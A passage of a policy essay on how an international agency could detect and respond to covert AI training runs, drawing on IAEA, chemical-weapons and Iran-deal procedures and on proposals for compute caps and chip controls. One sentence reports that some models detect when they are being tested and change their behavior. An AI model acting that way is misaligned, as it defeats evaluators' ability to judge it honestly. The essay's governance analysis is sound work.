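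These figures indicate which sites would be hard to hide, but they do not give a value for D. It could range from days, if an employee talked, to years, if nobody did. Baker and colleagues list whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among the main ways to find a hidden site, but consider the effectiveness of all three unclear. Intelligence services may also withhold what they know, as the American ones did at first with Syria's reactor.

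### What better algorithms do to the window

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Epoch AI estimates that the number needed falls by a factor of about three each year, with a plausible range of two to six. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 a year from now, and 10^24, the cap in the draft treaty, in a little over four years. If the number fell by a factor of six each year, it would reach the cap in about two and a half years.

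A violator could use the savings from better algorithms to finish sooner, which would shorten L. After a year in which algorithms became three times as efficient, a 100-day run would take 33 days on the same chips, and a response as slow as the one to North Korea would come 45 days too late even if the run were detected on its first day. Or the violator could keep the run at 100 days and use a third of the chips, which would make the site harder to find and so lengthen D.

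Anthropic published evidence of this progress on December 4, 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

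Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some capable models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. He also expects that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods developed since would reduce this to 10^26. If he is right, a cap of 10^25 would still block a model of that strength for about two years at the threefold rate, though a treaty might take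 longer than that to negotiate.

Small secret projects may benefit less than these rates suggest. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In an example with invented numbers, one method makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. A violator with a few hundred chips would therefore gain little from some of the best methods, but one with 25,000 chips would get most of their benefit.

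A violator would probably also need chips and time for experiments before the main run. Companies that follow the leaders should in theory need fewer experiments. Epoch AI checked this against the accounts of two Chinese developers and found that MiniMax's spending fitted the theory but Z.ai's did not.

Scher and colleagues would deal with algorithmic progress by restricting algorithmic research, which would be harder to verify than a cap on compute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would have an expert panel lower the cap whenever a model reached a given performance level with less compute than before. This would keep dangerous runs illegal but would not make them take longer, so the agency would have to detect smaller runs and respond to them faster.

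### Whether the end of the run is the deadline

The timing condition assumes that the agency has failed once the training run is over. The main reason to think so is that a trained model is a set of files, which a government could copy onto drives within hours and store anywhere. Inspectors who destroyed one copy could not know whether it was the last. By contrast, the IAEA could monitor North Korea's unloaded fuel for eight years because the fuel stayed in one place and inspectors could count it.

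The agency may have to act even earlier, because developers save versions of a model during training. Stopping a 100-day run on day 78 leaves the violator with a model that has had 78 percent of the planned training. At the threefold rate, less than three months of algorithmic progress would make up for the missing operations.

Training can also continue later, or start from an existing model. Most developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Kaplan's data include three versions of Claude Sonnet that were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A violator might therefore take a legal model and secretly do only the later training. The limit would have to count operations in both stages, and inspectors would have to look for shorter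 runs.

The agency would have more time to address dangers that depend on large-scale use of a model. A single copy might be enough to help with a cyberattack, but running many thousands of copies, for instance to automate AI research, takes a great many chips. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check large-scale use as well as training, so an agency that missed a training run could still find the chips running the model and stop them.

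A hidden data center also takes time to build and equip before training can start. Under the draft treaty, gathering more than 16 H100s at an unmonitored site is already a violation, so the agency could open a case during construction. At the pace of the Libya case, it could get a Council statement before the end of a 100-day run if it found the site more than 22 days before the run began. At the pace of the Syria case, it would need almost three years' warning just to reach a finding of noncompliance before the run ended.

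The IAEA has acted on this kind of evidence before, when it found Syria in noncompliance over a reactor that had never operated. An AI agency would not get the extra time that construction provides if a run took place inside a declared data center, because the building and the chips would already be there.

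## Procedures that could make an AI agency faster

An AI agency could move from an alarm to a response in less than three weeks by combining deadlines from existing treaties and recent AI proposals. Most of the IAEA's steps have no deadline, so a new treaty could remove much of the delay by setting some. But a deadline only helps once someone starts the procedure. By 2025 no state had used the fastest inspection procedure in force, and European governments waited more than five years to trigger the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran. The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, would also have to accept rules that could apply to them.

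### Getting evidence sooner

In declared data centers, an AI agency could monitor continuously instead of visiting every few months. Scher and colleagues would let it use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network meters, and devices on the chips themselves. Under their proposal, a training run above 10^22 operations could not start until both an American and a Chinese inspector had approved it in writing.

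A treaty could also shorten the time before governments hear of an alarm. IAEA staff questioned North Korea for about seven months before they showed the Board their evidence. A treaty could instead require an AI agency to tell its whole governing body about any alarm that its staff had not cleared within a few days.

Finding secret sites would still depend on intelligence, and governments kept what they knew about Libya and Syria from the IAEA. The draft treaty requires a country that discovers a run above the limits to report it but sets no deadline, and Scher and colleagues deliberately do not require anyone to spy. A deadline would be hard to enforce, since outsiders rarely know when an intelligence service learned something. Whistleblowers may help here. The draft would let them report directly to the agency, void any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from doing so, and offer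 them and their families asylum.

Some critics doubt that the IAEA is a suitable model for an AI agency. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the IAEA's strength is physical measurement, such as counting centrifuges and measuring isotopes. AI capabilities cannot be measured this way, because a test can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models also detect when they are being tested and change their behavior.

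This is a strong objection to an agency that would judge how dangerous a model is, but a weaker one to an agency that would count chips and operations. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that many researchers had turned to chips for this reason. One of them, Mauricio Baker, concluded in 2023 that verification might become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons if treaties focused on hardware. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and copied model weights have no close nuclear counterpart.

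Evidence of training is also easier to destroy. Inspectors could date North Korea's plutonium work years later from a smear of dust, but an operator can delete a model's files and logs within minutes and say that the chips were serving customers. Gomes (2026) proposes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the hardware produce a signed record of every training run above a set size. The operator of a declared site could then no longer falsify its training history. Most chips now in use cannot produce such records, and they will remain in service for years.

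### A deadline for the state's explanation

Syria and Iran prolonged their cases by giving partial answers to questions. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits this tactic. Under Article IX, a state has 10 days to explain a suspected breach, but another member can request an inspection without waiting for the explanation, so a partial answer doesn't stop the process.

Scher and colleagues propose halving this period. They would require the accused state to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and they think even five days may be too long.

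Short deadlines could lead the agency to act on false alarms. If it monitored 500 data centers and each had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in any month, it would get about 60 false alarms a year. If a real violation occurred once every five years, there would be about 300 false alarms for each violation. An agency that declared a breach whenever five days passed without a good explanation would often make false accusations, and governments would soon stop listening to it.

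A missed deadline should therefore lead to an inspection rather than directly to a finding of noncompliance. If explanations resolved nine in ten alarms, the agency in this example would need about six inspections a year to check the rest. The draft treaty allows up to 20 in each country.

The agency could also have chips switched off temporarily while it checks. Under the draft, operators must do this whenever the agency's methods cannot give enough assurance about how the chips are used. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100 chips, 25,000 of them cost about $780 million. If they last four years, each week they sit idle wastes roughly $3.7 million, plus the lost business. However, the agency could compensate an operator that turned out to be innocent more easily than it could undo a finding of noncompliance.

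### Inspections that go ahead unless the council stops them

The chemical weapons treaty also has the fastest inspection procedure among the treaties discussed here. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all 41 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

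An annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the rest of the timetable.

| Time | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The accused state learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another |
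| 36 hours | The team reaches the perimeter |
| 108 hours | The team gets access to the site |

If the state were given only the minimum notice, inspectors would enter the site within five days of the state hearing of the request. They could then stay for up to 84 hours. The IAEA has waited years for access to some sites.

But by 2025, 28 years after the treaty entered into force, no member had requested a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused can also retaliate with a request of its own. The IAEA's special inspections have fallen out of use too. An AI agency could make some inspections automatic, for instance after an unexplained alarm, so that no government would have to make an accusation.

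The chemical rules would need changes before they suited a data center. They let a state protect secrets by covering equipment, removing papers and logging off computers, but in a data center inspectors would need to check the computers. They also bar inspectors from searching people or private cars leaving the site, and somebody could carry a model out on a few drives. Scher and colleagues would require access within 24 hours of an inspection's approval and allow searches of everyone who leaves in the meantime. Somebody could still send a model out over the network, so the agency would also have to monitor the site's connections.

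Companies will worry about their trade secrets. The draft lets agency staff review training code and data under supervision, and it bars inspectors from taking storage devices away. But the agency must pass everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, and a French or Japanese company might reasonably object. Gomes would use cryptographic proofs to show, without revealing the model, that a run stayed within a limit. This would answer much of the objection, but Gomes says the method is still being researched at the scale required.

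### Findings that stand unless members vote them down

Neither the chemical weapons treaty nor the AI proposals set a deadline for deciding whether a violation occurred. The treaty's Executive Council must review an inspection report as soon as it arrives, but has no time limit for deciding whether there was a breach. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council determines violations, also without a deadline. Gomes proposes a body modeled partly on the IAEA and lists what should trigger closer scrutiny, such as unusual patterns of chip use or a missed report, but gives no voting rule or deadline for a finding.

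An AI treaty could extend the rule for challenge inspections to findings of noncompliance. For example, the inspectors' finding might take effect after seven days unless three quarters of the governing body voted against it. Six of the 35 members of the IAEA's Board voted against the finding on Syria, and under this rule they would have needed 27 votes to block it.

This would have saved only about a week in Syria's case, because most of the delay came before the Director General gave his judgment. The agency's technical staff would therefore need their own deadline. It could require them to report, within a fixed time after an alarm, whether they can verify that the state is complying. That question is easier to answer than whether the state has cheated, and the IAEA's paragraph 19 already allows a report when the agency can't verify compliance.

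Jenkins objects to leaving findings to the Director General, who might not want to make them. That objection applies here too, but a deadline and a duty to answer would reduce one official's power to delay. The vote would still let governments stop a badly mistaken finding.

The IAEA's members have never agreed on what counts as noncompliance. An AI treaty could avoid part of this dispute by setting numerical limits. Besides capping new training runs, Scher and colleagues would ban further training of existing models above 10^23 operations. They would also presume that any unauthorized work above the limits is meant to produce superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove the developer's intent.

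The agency will not be able to decide every case from numbers alone, because the draft also restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and experts could argue about that phrase for months. The Director-General could also change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, so a lawful run might become illegal halfway through. In that case, the agency could order a pause before it considered a finding of noncompliance.

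### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes otherwise

The 2015 Iran deal made the response automatic. Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, lifted the Council's earlier sanctions but let any country still taking part in the deal notify the Council of what it believed was a significant breach. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

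This reversed the effect of the veto. Russia and China can normally block sanctions, but under this procedure France, the United Kingdom or the United States could block the resolution needed to keep them lifted. It was also fast because it needed no collective finding.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on August 28, 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on September 19, with four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same count on September 26. The sanctions returned on schedule on September 28.

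Iran, Russia and China called the notification invalid. They argued that the three European governments had not completed the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their commitments by keeping sanctions on Iran. The Europeans replied that they had opened the dispute procedure in January 2020, and that Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent when the deal's limit was 3.67 percent.

The text of Resolution 2231 favors the Europeans. It encouraged countries to settle disputes through the deal's procedure, but it made the return of sanctions depend only on a participant's notification. It also mattered who counted as a participant. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States had tried to bring the sanctions back, and most Council members refused to recognize its notification.

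The 30-day rule legally restored the sanctions on time, but Russia and China still reject their restoration and obstruct enforcement. The rule also didn't make governments act early. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, but the Europeans didn't invoke the rule until less than two months before their right to restore the sanctions expired.

Gomes suggests an AI counterpart that would not depend on anyone being willing to make an accusation. Chips would have to prove at regular intervals that their owner was complying. Chips that missed a check-in would automatically lose some capabilities but would not shut down at once. If the owner still did not comply, its certification would be suspended. In serious cases, the agency would report the violator to an international enforcement body, and states could impose export controls and cut off the violator's access to shared computing power.

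Gomes does not say how often chips should check in, which would largely determine how fast the procedure works. If each check-in were valid for 30 days, a violator could disconnect its chips right afterward and train for a month. The chips would also need built-in security devices.

A violator might leave the treaty to escape its penalties, as North Korea tried to do in 1993. Rost considers easy withdrawal from the NPT one of the nuclear system's main weaknesses. The NPT's three-month notice period would end before a 100-day training run did. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

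### A possible timetable

The following timetable combines the fastest of these rules. The seven days for a finding are an assumption, since no existing treaty or AI proposal discussed here sets a deadline for one.

| Step | Rule | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation by the state | Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 5 |
| Access to the site | The same draft, once the council has approved an inspection | 1 |
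| Inspection | Chemical Weapons Convention, rounded up from 84 hours | 4 |
| Finding | Takes effect unless members vote it down | 7 |
| Response | Automatic limits on chips, or a 30-day wait as in the Iran deal | 0 or 30 |
| Total | | 17 or 47 |

If the agency detected a 100-day run on its first day, 83 days of the run would remain after the faster response and 53 after the slower one. Both responses would still come in time if the agency took 30 days to notice the run. If it detected a 29-day run on 100,000 H100s on the first day, the faster response would come 12 days before the run ended and the slower one 18 days after.

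The timetable holds only if the governing body approves the inspection on the day it receives the request. If the accused state can block that approval, it can prevent the later steps from starting.

### What the United States and China would have to accept

An AI agency would mainly be checking the United States and China, which both have a veto in the Security Council. None of the six states that the IAEA reported between 1991 and 2011 had one. Gomes cites 2025 Epoch AI figures showing that about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers is in the United States and about 15 percent is in China. Either country could veto a Council response against itself, as Russia and China have vetoed responses against other states in nuclear cases. Both countries would also have to agree beforehand to any rule that removed this protection.

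The draft by Scher and colleagues would let a country block inspections of its own sites. The governing council would start with only two members, the United States and China, and would decide by consensus. If American intelligence found a suspicious building in China, the Chinese government would have to approve the inspection, and the 24-hour deadline for access would begin only after it did. Each country could also veto the technical staff's decisions, presumably including an order to switch off its own chips.

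In this respect the draft's procedure is slower than the IAEA's, since the Board can find one of its own members in noncompliance by majority vote. Scher and colleagues want few decision makers so that the agreement can adapt quickly, and they expect both governments to verify compliance independently. This may be realistic, but it leaves the agency unable to overrule either government.

Excluding the accused from the vote, as the chemical weapons treaty does, would not work in a council with two members because the accuser would be the only judge. A larger council could include countries that both sides trusted, but then either side could lose a vote on its most valuable data centers.

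The failure of the Baruch Plan gives some reason for pessimism. Under this plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and no permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected it. It saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews. China could see a cap on AI training in much the same way while the United States has five times as much computing power.

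The Chemical Weapons Convention, however, is the best evidence that great powers can accept a fast procedure that applies to themselves, even when large private companies also use the technology. By joining it, the United States, China and Russia agreed that another member could have inspectors sent to any site in their territory. They cannot veto such an inspection or vote on whether to stop it.

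But this consent has never been tested. A 1998 US law lets the president refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty obliges the United States to permit it. The treaty's most serious cases also go to the Security Council, where the veto applies. The 2015 Iran deal is weaker evidence. Russia and China gave up their vetoes over penalties, as Goldschmidt's standing resolution would require, which Ford had doubted in 2009 that they would ever do. But they did so only for one other country, for 10 years, and for sanctions they had already voted for.

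The two governments might accept faster rules if each feared the other's secret training more than it disliked being inspected itself. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They expect no comparable agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what would make their competition stable. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" add that there is no consensus on AI's dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their treaty.

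If the United States and China had an AI agreement, either might be able to respond to a violation by the other without a vote. Under their Cold War missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance, and each knew that the other could withdraw if it found cheating. An AI agreement that worked this way would need quick and convincing evidence more than a quick formal finding of noncompliance. But the threat of withdrawal works only as a deterrent. If China responded to a covert American training run by starting its own, the American run would continue and the agreement would be over.

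Both countries could also consent in advance through controls on their chips. Scher and colleagues mention "mutual killswitches" that would let each country permanently shut off the other's monitored clusters, and operating licenses that several countries would have to keep renewing. Gomes, by contrast, wants to require several parties to agree before anyone can slow down a chip or revoke its license.

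If several countries must agree to stop a chip, the accused country can refuse and the run continues. If they must all agree to keep it running, any one of them can end the run, but could also shut down chips that a rival's banks and hospitals depend on. A country is unlikely to give its main rival that power. Gomes cites the researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could put off even allies.

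A narrower switch might be easier to accept. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than answering users' questions did. The agreement could therefore let either side slow these connections at a suspected site while leaving ordinary services running, so a false alarm would do much less harm. The switch would not help with hidden sites whose chips lacked it. For those, the United States and China would still have to rely on each other's consent or on their own intelligence.

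### Responses outside the Security Council

A group of countries could act against another country without asking the Security Council. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international AI agency that would certify how countries regulate advanced AI. Under a separate agreement, countries without certification could not import the most advanced chips. A few governments could enforce this because few companies make the necessary parts. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' list of dual-use goods has six to 59 manufacturers.

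No permanent member could veto such a ban, and the coalition could agree on the conditions years in advance. But the ban would only block future imports, so a state that already had 25,000 H100s could finish its run and look for replacements later. The ban would mainly deter violations and keep secret sites small. Cutting off rented computing power would be much faster, because a cloud provider can close an account within minutes. However, a government planning a covert run would probably avoid foreign providers.

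Chip bans also depend on the countries that control the supply. A coalition that included the United States could put pressure on most countries, but it would have less influence over China, which makes some AI chips of its own. A coalition against the United States would lack the leading chip designer. Countries that could not buy chips might see the arrangement as a club for the rich, a complaint many have long made about the NPT.

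Scher and colleagues go much further. If there is "credible evidence" of a project to build superintelligence, their draft would let any member sabotage it by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. Except in an emergency, members should first try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The other members would promise not to retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang similarly expect rival powers to deter one another by threatening to attack AI infrastructure, as Hatz describes.

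An attack without the governing council's prior approval would be the fastest response, and for many countries probably the most frightening threat. It would also be the most dangerous way to act on a false alarm, especially against a state with nuclear weapons. The draft does not define credible evidence, and the council would review an attack only afterward. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block any ruling that its own attack had been unjustified. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the UN Charter recognizes self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack.

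Israel's bombing of Dair Alzour shows another drawback of military attacks. It left inspectors without a building to examine, and the IAEA did not say what the building had been until more than three and a half years later. An attack on a data center could stop a run overnight, but it would not recover copies of the model already moved elsewhere, and it could destroy the records that would show whether the accusation was true.
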